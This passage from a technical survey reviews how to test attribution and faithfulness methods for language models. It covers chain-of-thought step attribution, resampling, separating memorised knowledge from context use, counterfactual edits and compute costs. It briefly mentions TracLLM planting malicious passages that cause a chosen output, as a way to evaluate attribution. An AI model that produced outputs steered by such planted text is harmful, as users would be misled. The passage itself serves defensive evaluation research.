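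One of their examples is a question about how important it is that religious minorities can practice freely. The phrase "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability" occurs twice in the model's thoughts and again in its response. If the tester blocks the first occurrence, the model can still copy the phrase from the second, although it may have written the second only because of the first. As with duplicate passages, the tester has to remove both to see the response's dependence on them.

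The same problem affects a supplied passage. In DROP, if the thoughts quote a number from the paragraph, removing the sentence it came from may have little effect on the answer, so the thoughts get credit that belongs partly to the paragraph. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) addresses this for models that read images as well as text by adding up direct and indirect influence throughout the reasoning.

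*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures direct effects between all the steps of a response. Its main method, AttriCoT, deletes one prompt sentence or reasoning step at a time and measures the average log-probability per token of every later step. Each run covers all the later steps, so 10 prompt sentences and 40 response steps require 50 runs. A linear model then turns the measurements into a table of how much each step influenced each later one.

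To evaluate the table, the study removed up to 20% of the steps before a given step, highest-scoring first, and measured the area under the curve of log-probability drops. Larger is better. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of math word problems:

| Model | AttriCoT | KL divergence after masking each sentence | The model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8B | 231 | 196 | 107 |
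| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 14B | 217 | 182 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 3, 8B | 139 | 123 | 61 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 167 | 161 | 67 |

Each column shows the better of the available variants that use no more runs than AttriCoT. AttriCoT outperforms the KL method by 3 to 19%, but it has an advantage because it estimates drops in log-probability, which the evaluation measures. The models' own rankings of which steps mattered scored at most about half as well.

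The same study found that the prompt's relative influence was high at the start of the reasoning, fell, and then rose again to a peak about 50 to 80% of the way through. The researchers suggest that the models were checking their answers against the question, but have not confirmed this. The prompt can evidently still have substantial direct effects even when a lot of intermediate text is available.

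### Letting the reasoning continue differently

If a tester deletes a step but keeps the later ones, whatever the model derived from that step stays in the text. To measure the step's total effect, the tester has to let the model regenerate everything after it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) does this by resampling the text after a given point many times. It found that artificial edits to the reasoning had small and unstable effects on decision-making tasks compared with resampling. A small change after such an edit is therefore weak evidence that the step didn't matter.

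Resampling can make an important step look unimportant, because the model may write the removed step again in different words. If it does so in 9 of 10 samples, the answers will hardly change, even if every answer depends on that step. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the content no longer appears anywhere in the later text. They report the number of attempts this takes, which they call resilience, separately from the effect on the output once the content is absent.

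*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to compare the influence of different kinds of reasoning sentences. In two models that DeepSeek had trained to reason, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence than those that did a calculation or recalled a fact. A plan works largely by determining which steps come next, so a test that keeps those steps fixed would miss most of its influence.

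## Tests that control what the model already knows

Removing text from the context does not remove what the model learned in training. This in-weight knowledge can hide a passage's influence, just as a duplicate passage can, because the model can still state it without the context.

Suppose a context contains one passage with the year a bridge opened and another about the bridge's paint. Two models both answer "It opened in 1932", but only one of them learned the year in training. With invented numbers, the response log-probabilities might be:

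| | Full context | Without the date passage | Without the paint passage | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never learned the year | −0.9 | −4.0 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Model that learned the year | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

For the first model, the date passage scores 3.1 and the paint passage scores 0. For the second, they score 0.1 and 0, a difference that noise could easily produce. So an ordinary removal test can't distinguish a relevant passage from an irrelevant one if the model already knows the answer.

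Running the model without any context is a limited check on what it already knows. If the answer stays likely, the model probably knew it, and duplicate passages can't be the explanation because the tester has removed them too. But the test removes all the context at once, so it doesn't show which passages contain information the model already knew.

### A benchmark with passages of known origin

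Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, control the knowledge stored in a model's weights by comparing a base model with a copy fine-tuned on part of the material. Their benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from held-out texts.

To find the passages, they split both collections into 500-token chunks and searched each collection with the question and its correct answer. GPT-4o rated the ten best matches from each collection for relevance, and the top three from each were added to the context. GPT-4o then rewrote the six passages, in shuffled order, as one continuous document with a marker at the start of each passage.

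Without context, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of questions correctly before fine-tuning and 76.6% afterwards. Qwen3-8B went from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Two of the measures are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that use accuracy instead of probability. Let $a$ be the base model's accuracy with the full context, with no context, with only the $k$ highest-scoring passages, or with those passages removed:

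$$\text{usefulness} = \frac{a_{\text{only}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{removed}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}$$

Higher scores are better for both usefulness and removal impact. Suppose a model correctly answers 50 of 100 questions without context and 70 with the full context, a gain of 20. If it answers 66 with only the top passages, usefulness is (66 − 50)/20 = 0.80. If it answers 60 when those passages are removed from the full context, removal impact is (70 − 60)/20 = 0.50. The combined score, BCS, is the square root of their product, here 0.63.

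Ranking consistency, or CAC, compares how an attribution method ranks the passages for the base model and for the fine-tuned one. It uses rank-biased overlap, whose standard form is

$$\text{CAC} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d} \rho^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ passages in the two rankings. Trinh and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5, so agreement about the top passage counts for half of the total. They also report the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, which they call APS.

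Source separation precision is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as in-weight (from the fine-tuning texts) or in-context (from the held-back texts). Attribution methods return scores instead of labels, so Trinh and colleagues add a rule. For two of the methods, let $s_i$ be a passage's score divided by the highest score, with negative scores set to zero, and let $p_0$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how well the fine-tuned model recovers its response without context. The passage counts as in-context if $s_i$ is positive and

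$$s_i \ge p_0\,(1 - s_i)$$

If $p_0$ is 1, the passage must score at least half the top score. For the other two methods, a passage counts as in-context if it receives at least one sixth of the total positive score, which is an equal share here.

### Results for four attribution methods

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite and three other methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores, and TracLLM (2025) searches for influential passages by repeatedly splitting the context in half. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of response tokens with those of context tokens and divides credit among the closest matches.

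| Model and method | Usefulness, k = 1 | Removal impact, k = 1 | Usefulness, k = 3 | Removal impact, k = 3 | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B: TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B: AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B: TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
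| Qwen3-8B: ContextCite | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B: TokenShapley | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B: AttriBoT | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B: TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B: ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B: TokenShapley | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B: AttriBoT | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
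| Qwen3-32B: TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

TracLLM has the highest BCS in seven of the nine combinations of model and k. On the Qwen models, usefulness is always higher than removal impact. The top passages are often enough for the model to answer the question, but it can often answer without them because the other passages contain similar information.

The ranking consistency of 0.34 to 0.37 is barely above chance, since two random orders of six passages would have an average consistency of about 0.32. Trinh and colleagues plausibly conclude that rankings depend on what the model knows, but they report no control that fine-tunes a model on unrelated text. If the scores of six similar passages are close together, any small change to the model could reorder them. The original and fine-tuned models also disagree about many answers when they have no context, where fine-tuning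 raised accuracy by 34 points for Llama and 43 points for Qwen3-8B. If they differ as much with the context, many pairs of rankings may explain different answers.

The scores themselves are more direct evidence. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which depend on the response's log-probability, shifted lower. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, and they don't depend on that log-probability.

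Source separation stayed close to the 0.50 expected by chance for every method, with a best result of 0.52. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, the scores also failed to separate the two kinds of passage at any other cutoff, so the rule for turning scores into labels does not explain the poor results.

However, how the test selects questions makes this result almost inevitable. It keeps only questions that the base model gets wrong and the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context. If the fine-tuned model doesn't need the context, removing a held-back passage should have as little effect as removing one the model was trained on. The labels record which collection a passage came from, but the methods measure how much the answer depends on the passage.

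It is also unclear what the model learned from fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues describe training on the texts, but when they define the source separation sample, they describe the questions and answers as drawn from the training data too. An accuracy of 96.8% would be much less surprising if the model had trained on the questions and answers rather than only on background texts. It would then have learned the answers, making both kinds of passage redundant. The base models' original training data may also have included some of the held-back texts.

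### The number of questions behind the ratios

Neither the paper nor an earlier poster on the project, *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution* (2026), gives the number of questions used to test the attribution methods. The usefulness and removal impact ratios give some indication of it. If the full context lets a model answer 20 more questions correctly, for example, every ratio must be a multiple of 1/20.

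For Llama, all 18 values for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, rounded to two decimals. The model therefore very probably answered a net total of only eight more questions correctly with the full context than without it. The no-context accuracies of 42.2% and 76.6% would fit a small sample, since they match 27 and 49 correct answers out of 64, but they also match many other sample sizes.

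The Llama results are too noisy to rank the methods. The gain is eight questions, with a standard error of nearly three, so each question changes a ratio by 0.125. At k = 3, ContextCite and AttriBoT differ in usefulness by one question. TracLLM's removal impact falls from 0.75 at k = 1 to 0.38 at k = 3, so removing three passages apparently did less harm than removing one.

TokenShapley's values for Llama are not multiples of one eighth. The denominator should be the same for all four methods, because accuracy with the full context and with no context doesn't depend on the attribution method. Trinh and colleagues may have tested TokenShapley on different questions.

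Every Qwen3-8B value is consistent with a gain of 43 questions. The Qwen3-32B values include both 0.56 and 0.57, which requires a gain of more than 50 questions if the methods share a sample. TracLLM's lead on these two models is more credible, but the samples still appear to be far smaller than 1,987.

Trinh and colleagues also measured top-k drops and the LDS, which ranked the methods differently from APS. They take this as evidence that measures based on likelihood are insufficient. But the datasets also differed, since they computed APS on the cybersecurity questions and the others on TyDi QA, HotpotQA and news summaries.

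Some of the top-1 drops are also hard to explain. No method can beat exact leave-one-out scores on this test, yet on TyDi QA with Llama, ContextCite has a drop of 64.2 and AttriBoT, which approximates those scores, has a drop of only 38.9. Either the approximation was poor on this model, or the methods explained different responses or used different sources.

### Whether a low score for known content is an error

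Trinh and colleagues distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it contains. They want a passage that supports a correct answer to score highly even if the model has also learned its content. In their example, a documentation passage confirms that a function works in version 1.x of a library. If the model has already learned this, the passage may score close to zero, and software that discards low-scoring passages would remove the evidence a programmer needs to check the answer.

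Under the causal definition, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, the low score is correct because the model would have given the same answer without the passage. Ranking consistency therefore penalizes accurate methods, because fine-tuning makes the model depend less on the passages it has learned, and accurate scores should change as a result. A method that counted the words each passage shares with the question would have perfect consistency even though it ignored the model completely.

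The causal reading is the better one for a faithfulness test, since faithfulness concerns what the output depends on. The example is still a real problem, but it comes from using a causal score to decide what supports a claim. How a supporting but already known passage should score depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Score it should receive | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the text that caused a wrong or manipulated answer | Low | Removal |
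| Shorten the context without changing the answers | Low | Joint removal of all the text to be cut |
| Let a reader check a claim | High | Entailment model or human judgment |
| Train a model to cite evidence | High | Entailment model or human judgment |

*CiteEval* (2025) classifies a sentence as the model's own knowledge only if a reader could not find its content in the context or reasonably infer it from the context. A fact the model learned in training therefore counts as retrieved if any passage states it.

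Trinh and colleagues warn that the problem affects SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues' method for training models to cite. If the model already knows a fact, it gives the statement a high probability both with only the cited sentences and without them, so the reward is close to zero for good and bad citations alike and provides little training signal.

A company may also want to know whether its system can still reveal a document's content once the document is no longer in the search index. The tester can check this without an attribution score by removing the document and any copies, then seeing whether the model still gives the information.

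### Dependence and the source a model used

If both memory and a passage can supply the answer, the model may use the passage even though it could have answered without it. A score near zero therefore does not show that the model answered from memory.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created examples in which a model could get a name from only one source, either its memory or a Wikipedia passage. They first asked the model for the name without showing it the passage. If the model knew the name, they deleted it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left it in, so the model had to read it. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two cases from the model's internal activity as it began to answer.

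The probe's F1 score was 0.91 to 0.92 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so word choice explains some of the probe's performance but not most of it. When Brink and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe classified 92% of the answers as recalled. The probe was therefore not just detecting whether a passage was present.

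When both memory and the passage could supply the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as read from the context. If this is right, models usually take the answer from the passage even when they have memorized it, and a removal test would give these passages low scores although the model used them. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows the true source of these answers. The probe may also respond partly to the answer's presence in the text, since its accuracy fell to 0.72 when the correct answer appeared in an unrelated paragraph.

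### Counterfactual edits that keep the text natural

Replacing a fact, as *Cited but Unused* does, can be more informative than deleting it. If the tester changes 1932 to 1957 in the date passage and the model answers "1957", the answer must have come from the passage, whether or not the model knew the real year. An edit can also keep the text fluent, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar input.

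Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, built a test for decoder models from such edits, but applied it to classification instead of facts in a context. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the words that an attribution method marks as important. They trained the editor on texts with 5 to 50% of the tokens masked. Each training example contained the masked text, its label, and then the original text, so the editor learned to fill gaps to suit a given label.

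The test itself has four steps:

1. The model being explained classifies a text, and an attribution method scores the tokens for why the model chose this label over the second most likely one.
2. The tester masks the top 10% of tokens.
3. The editor fills the gaps, with the second most likely label as its target.
4. If the prediction doesn't change, the tester masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

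An attribution method does better if the prediction changes after fewer tokens have been masked. With "The acting was superb", a good method would mask "superb" first, and the editor might replace it with "dull".

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran the test on two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one trained off the shelf to follow instructions. They compared the two because fine-tuning for one task makes a model less sensitive to unnatural text, so a removal test might seem reliable on a fine-tuned classifier but fail on the general-purpose models that most people use.

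They called an edited text out-of-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of 200 original texts. On the short film reviews of SST-2, using three attribution methods, the rates were:

| How the important tokens were replaced | Fine-tuned model | Off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor, Pythia with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters | 0.4–1.3% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Editor, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters | 0.7–2.0% | 6.4–10.9% |
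| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| A mask or unknown-word token | 0–1.8% | 93.3–99.8% |

The difference for the off-the-shelf model is large and supports using natural edits. The low rates for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognize odd text. The fine-tuned model's predictions on damaged text could therefore be unreliable even though the text doesn't register as unusual.

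The next table shows the average percentage of tokens masked with the smallest editor. Lower is better, and a text whose prediction never changed counts as 50%.

| Attribution method | SST-2: fine-tuned | SST-2: off the shelf | IMDb: fine-tuned | IMDb: off the shelf | AG News: fine-tuned | AG News: off the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 46.6 |
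| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

On the fine-tuned model, gradient size ranks first on both sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP do no better than random scores. On the off-the-shelf model, erasure ranks first on SST-2 and gradient × input on IMDb, but the top method's lead over random scores shrinks from about 11 to 4 points on SST-2 and from about 15 to 4 on IMDb. On AG News, a set of news articles, no method consistently beats random scores.

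The ranking of attribution methods also depends on how the tester erases the tokens. For the fine-tuned model, editors, deletion, blocked attention and placeholders all gave similar rankings. For the off-the-shelf model, only the three editors agreed well with one another. This favors the editors, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained all three in the same way, so they may share faults.

The editor may change a prediction without replacing the word that caused it. If the tester masks "was" in "The acting was superb", the editor can write "was never". The attribution method then gets credit for finding a place where a new word reverses the meaning, although "was" had nothing to do with the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the model being explained, and that the procedure may require too much computation for long texts.

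Later papers have mostly reused only parts of this procedure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates edits written by the model itself, measuring how often they change its prediction and how much of the original text they keep. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) edits the model's internal activity instead of the text. It uses integrated gradients to score the edit at each token, then cancels one edit at a time to check whether the scores match the effects. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits the model's stored knowledge to test faithfulness measures, and recommends further work on contrastive methods that keep the input natural.

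Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, make small edits that remove only the key information from a context, then ask the same question with both versions. A model should answer from the original and decline to answer from the edited version. They define leakage as the probability of a correct answer when the key information is missing. Leakage indicates in-weight knowledge, although some correct answers may be guesses. Most of the 39 models were more likely to answer without enough information than to decline when they had it. With the key information missing, Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of questions, rightly or wrongly, and 57% when it reasoned first. Before running a removal test, a tester could use such pairs to find the questions that a model can answer from memory.

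### Planted facts in the context

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tested models with passages that contradicted facts the models had memorized. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used its memory. If a second passage names a third city, the answer also shows which passage the model used.

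They compared four ways of scoring the context tokens on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The methods were feature ablation, which replaces one token at a time with a padding token; integrated gradients; attention; and their own method, MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head that most favors the model's answer over the competing one and uses that head's attention weights as the scores.

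Sun and colleagues measured how much each method's five highest scores reduce uncertainty about the source of the answer, and found that even the best method left most of it. For passages that contradicted the model's memory, feature ablation reduced this uncertainty by about 20%, MechLight by 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention by about 9%. With two passages, MechLight reduced uncertainty about which one the model used by about 25% and feature ablation by 18%.

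Controlling what the model already knows is an important check on erasure tests. Integrated gradients and attention did well on the faithfulness measures that Sun and colleagues also ran, but high scores on those measures did not mean that a method could identify the source of an answer.

All four methods also had a position bias in long contexts. Feature ablation and integrated gradients favored the later passage, while attention and MechLight favored the earlier one. The bias remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so the passages' content did not cause it.

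MechLight's results need some caution. It chooses its attention head by comparing the context answer with the memory answer, and the direction of the comparison depends on which one the model gave. The test checks whether the scores reveal which answer the model gave, so MechLight's scores may partly reflect information it was already given. Brink and colleagues object more generally to contradictory passages. A model that has to choose between conflicting claims may not behave as it does when memory and context agree, so the results may not apply to ordinary questions.

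*TracLLM* plants malicious text that causes a particular output, so it does not need a conflict between facts. It then measures what share of the identified passages were planted and what share of the planted passages the method found. The planted passages are probably as easy to find as the attacks that Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted.

### Planted facts in the training data

The tester can also plant facts in the weights. *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupts half of the training examples for each of 20 entities by consistently substituting another entity. When the model repeats the error, the test looks for the training examples responsible. It keeps only errors that appear in all five runs, because training on a false fact doesn't guarantee that the model will state it.

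*DataDignity* (2026) uses 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. Language models wrote the articles, and the target models were then trained further on them. Since the subjects do not exist, the target models' original training should not have covered them. The task is to find the article that supports a later response. Both benchmarks evaluate attribution to training data, so neither tests how much a model relies on a passage in its context when its weights already store the same fact.

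Invented facts could also fix the main problems with WMDP-Cyber++. A tester could invent a set of facts and train a model on half of them without ever showing it the test questions. Each fact would then appear in one passage of a context, surrounded by irrelevant text:

| | Effect of removing the passage | Effect of changing the fact in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not learn the fact | Large | The answer changes |
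| The model learned the fact but reads the passage | Small | The answer changes |
| The model learned the fact and relies on memory | Small | The answer stays the same |
| The passage is irrelevant | Small | The answer stays the same |

Removal and editing together distinguish the first three cases. The last two cases give the same results on both tests because the model doesn't depend on the passage in either, but the tester can tell them apart by checking whether the passage states the fact.

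## The cost of testing large models on long inputs

An erasure test runs the model once for each removal, so its running time depends on the number of removals, the size of the model and the length of the text. Removing each sentence in turn takes minutes for a few pages but months for a million tokens.

### The cost of leave-one-out

In a forward pass, the model reads a text once and computes its token probabilities. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Suppose a model has $P$ parameters and the context has $|C|$ sources of $T$ tokens each. Removing one source leaves $T(|C|-1)$ tokens, and leave-one-out does this for all $|C|$ sources, so the number of operations is

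$$2PT\,|C|\,(|C|-1)$$

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel use this estimate in *AttriBoT*, which combines several ways to make leave-one-out cheaper.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 100 sentences of 50 tokens, the formula gives $6.9 \times 10^{16}$ operations. This takes about three minutes at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a plausible rate for one data-center processor. A million-token context has 20,000 such sentences and requires $2.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 81 days at the same rate. A context 200 times as long requires about 40,000 times as many operations because the test has 200 times as many runs and each run processes about 200 times as many tokens.

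Measured times grow roughly as the formula predicts. *TracLLM* reports leave-one-out times for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents split into 100-word passages. The test took an average of 192 seconds for documents of about 11,200 words and 464 seconds for documents of about 18,400 words. The time increased by a factor of 2.4 for documents 1.6 times as long, slightly less than the predicted factor of 2.7.

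### Attention and long responses

The formula omits attention, which compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and adds up their values. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 heads of 128 numbers, so one pair of tokens takes about 4 × 80 × 64 × 128 = 2.6 million operations. A token in a text of $n$ tokens has $n/2$ earlier tokens on average, so attention adds about 1.3 million × $n$ operations per token to the 140 billion for the parameters.

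Attention adds 5% to the computation at 5,000 tokens. At about 107,000 tokens, it takes as much computation as everything else combined. At a million tokens, it multiplies the computation for each run by about ten, and the 81 days become more than two years. Llama 3.1 accepts at most 128,000 tokens, so the million-token figures are for a hypothetical model of the same shape. Attention takes less computation in models that restrict it to part of the text.

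The formula also leaves out the question and the response. This is reasonable for short answers, but a reasoning model may generate 10,000 tokens from a 5,000-token context. Each run then processes about 15,000 tokens, so the test takes about three times as much compute as the formula predicts.

### Computing scores and testing them

A method that takes little compute to produce scores can still take a lot to test. Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM needs no additional forward passes to compute its scores, but their test uses three random masks at each of 19 shares of retained words, or 57 runs per measure for each tested token. Testing every fifth token of a 200-token response on both measures takes 4,560 runs, about 46 times as many as leave-one-out on 100 sentences. Using 15 masks at each share would make the averages steadier but take 285 runs per measure for each token.

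*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also notes that its test takes more computation than any of the attribution methods it compares. In the earlier example with 10 prompt sentences and 40 reasoning steps, scoring takes about 50 runs, but the test takes about 220 because it removes earlier steps one after another for every step of the response. Doubling the length of both the prompt and the reasoning raises scoring to about 100 runs and testing to about 920.

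Tests on passages take much less compute. The top-k drop takes one run for each value of $k$, plus a run with the full context. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) needs many random ablations, but the tester can reuse them for every method, so scoring ten methods takes no more ablation runs than scoring one. These ablations must be different from any used to fit a surrogate model. The LDS is noisy when there are few ablations. If a method's scores have no predictive value, its LDS varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.18 for 32 ablations and 0.10 for 100.

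### Reusing cached computation

Deleting text leaves the keys and values of all earlier tokens unchanged. If the tester deletes sentence 60 of 100, the software can reuse the stored keys and values of the first 59 sentences and process only what follows. Averaged over all sentences, this saves half of the work:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} 2PT\,(|C|-i) = PT\,|C|\,(|C|-1)$$

In practice, *AttriBoT* found a speed-up of about 1.6 times. The gap may be partly because the model has to process the question and response again in every run. Caching doesn't affect the validity of the test, because it changes the scores only by small rounding differences.

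Storing the cache can be a problem. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 0.33 megabytes per token at the usual precision, which comes to 1.6 gigabytes for 5,000 tokens and about 330 gigabytes for a million. Caching also saves very little computation when the tester removes random halves of the context, as ContextCite does. On average, only one sentence comes before the first removed one, so the model must reprocess nearly all the remaining text.

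### Removing paragraphs before sentences

In hierarchical removal, the tester removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then removes sentences only within those. Suppose the 100 sentences form 20 paragraphs of five. Removing each paragraph in turn takes 20 runs. If the tester keeps four paragraphs and discards the rest, the next 20 runs process only 19 sentences each. The total cost is $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, less than a quarter of the original. As the context grows, the speed-up approaches the number of sentences per paragraph.

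This only works if important sentences are in paragraphs that also score highly. *AttriBoT* tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA. The drop from removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the drops from removing its sentences one at a time. This strongly supports the assumption, though a few paragraphs with very large drops can dominate such a correlation.

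The method fails when two paragraphs state the same fact. Both score near zero in the first round, so the tester may discard both. If one remains by chance, its sentences can receive high scores in the second round because the other copy is gone. Those scores are correct for the shortened context but not for the full context the model answered from. Putting the discarded paragraphs back before removing sentences is safer. In the example, this raises the total to about 40 full-length runs, still less than half the computation of leave-one-out.

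AttriBoT strongly recommends removing duplicates from the input before scoring it. This suits a system that can remove them before it answers. To explain an answer the model has already given, the tester should start from the original context, duplicates included, and erase all copies of a fact together.

### Letting a smaller model compute the scores

A smaller model from the same family can run forced scoring on the large model's response. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one reduces the compute by a factor of almost nine, and using a 1-billion-parameter one reduces it by a factor of 70.

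On HotpotQA, *AttriBoT* found that the 8-billion-parameter model's leave-one-out scores correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. The correlation was still 0.88 for the 1-billion-parameter model. Substitutes from another model family, such as Mistral 7B for the large Llama model, were somewhat less accurate.

These correlations are high, but the scores measure how much the small model depends on each passage, not the large one. A large model has usually memorized more facts from training, so it may answer without a passage that the small model needs. The small model would then give the passage a high score although the large model hardly depends on it. The opposite error can occur if only the large model can combine two distant passages. A correlation over many sentences doesn't show how often such errors affect the few sentences that matter.

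A tester can use the small model only to choose candidate sources, then score them with the large one. In AttriBoT's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sources included 85% of the sources with unusually high scores on the large model. For 100 sentences, this two-step method takes $8.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations if the large model sees only the ten candidates. Removing one candidate at a time from the full context takes $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ operations but gives exact leave-one-out scores for the candidates. Either way, the tester may miss important sources that the small model ranked too low.

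*RoPE-LIME* (2026) applies the idea to closed models. An open model supplies the probabilities for the closed model's response, and a linear fit turns them into scores. The tester can only check the scores by removing the passages, having the closed model write new answers, and seeing whether the answers change, because the closed model's own probabilities aren't available.

### The 300-fold speed-up

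AttriBoT's main claim is that it can compute scores more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out while matching the exact scores better than earlier methods do. This speed-up combines all these savings and uses a small model in place of the large one. On HotpotQA, an average context has 41 sentences in 10 paragraphs. The cost formulas give a factor of about 3.3 for keeping three paragraphs, 1.6 for caching, and 70 for replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one. If these multiply, the total is about 360. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the other two savings give a factor of only about 5.

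The contexts were also short, averaging 1,249 to 4,116 tokens on the three question-answering datasets. The researchers shortened or excluded long documents in two of the datasets because exact leave-one-out would have been impractical.

The AttriBoT paper measured accuracy by how close to the top each less compute-intensive method ranked the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. This favors AttriBoT over ContextCite, whose scores describe contexts with about half the sources missing and would differ from leave-one-out scores even if they were perfect. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target, plain attention weights did well enough that AttriBoT was no longer the best choice for every compute budget.

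*AttriBoT* also reports a 300-fold speed-up with a 10% loss of accuracy, where accuracy means agreement with the sentences that people had marked as important. This agreement fell less than agreement with the large model's own scores. This suggests that small models are good at finding relevant text, but it is weaker evidence about whether the large model used that text.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

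AT2, the attention-based method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, pays for the ablations once, in training, and then scores new responses without any. For each attention head, it measures how much attention the response gives to a source. The score is a weighted sum over all heads:

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to source $s_i$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the response's tokens. The weight $\theta_{\ell h}$ represents how useful that head is for attribution.

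Suppose one head gives 0.30 of its attention to a passage with a date and 0.05 to an irrelevant passage, while another head gives them 0.05 and 0.40. A plain average ranks the irrelevant passage first, with a score of 0.225 against 0.175 for the date passage. If AT2 has learned weights of 1.0 and 0.1 for the two heads, the weighted sum ranks the date passage first, with 0.305 against 0.09.

To learn the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random halves of the input and measured the probability of the original response. They adjusted the weights so that the sums of the scores best predicted these probabilities. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 forward passes. For a 70-billion-parameter model and examples of 1,000 tokens, that would take about six hours at the processor rate assumed above. Compared with running 32 new ablations for every response, training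 saves computation overall after about 2,000 responses.

The evaluation used Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four sets of questions and news summaries. AT2 consistently beat gradients and average attention on the top-5 drop and the LDS, and performed about as well as surrogate models fitted to many ablations of each example. The advantage over average attention matters most on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Computing the scores took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software had to recompute attention weights it hadn't stored.

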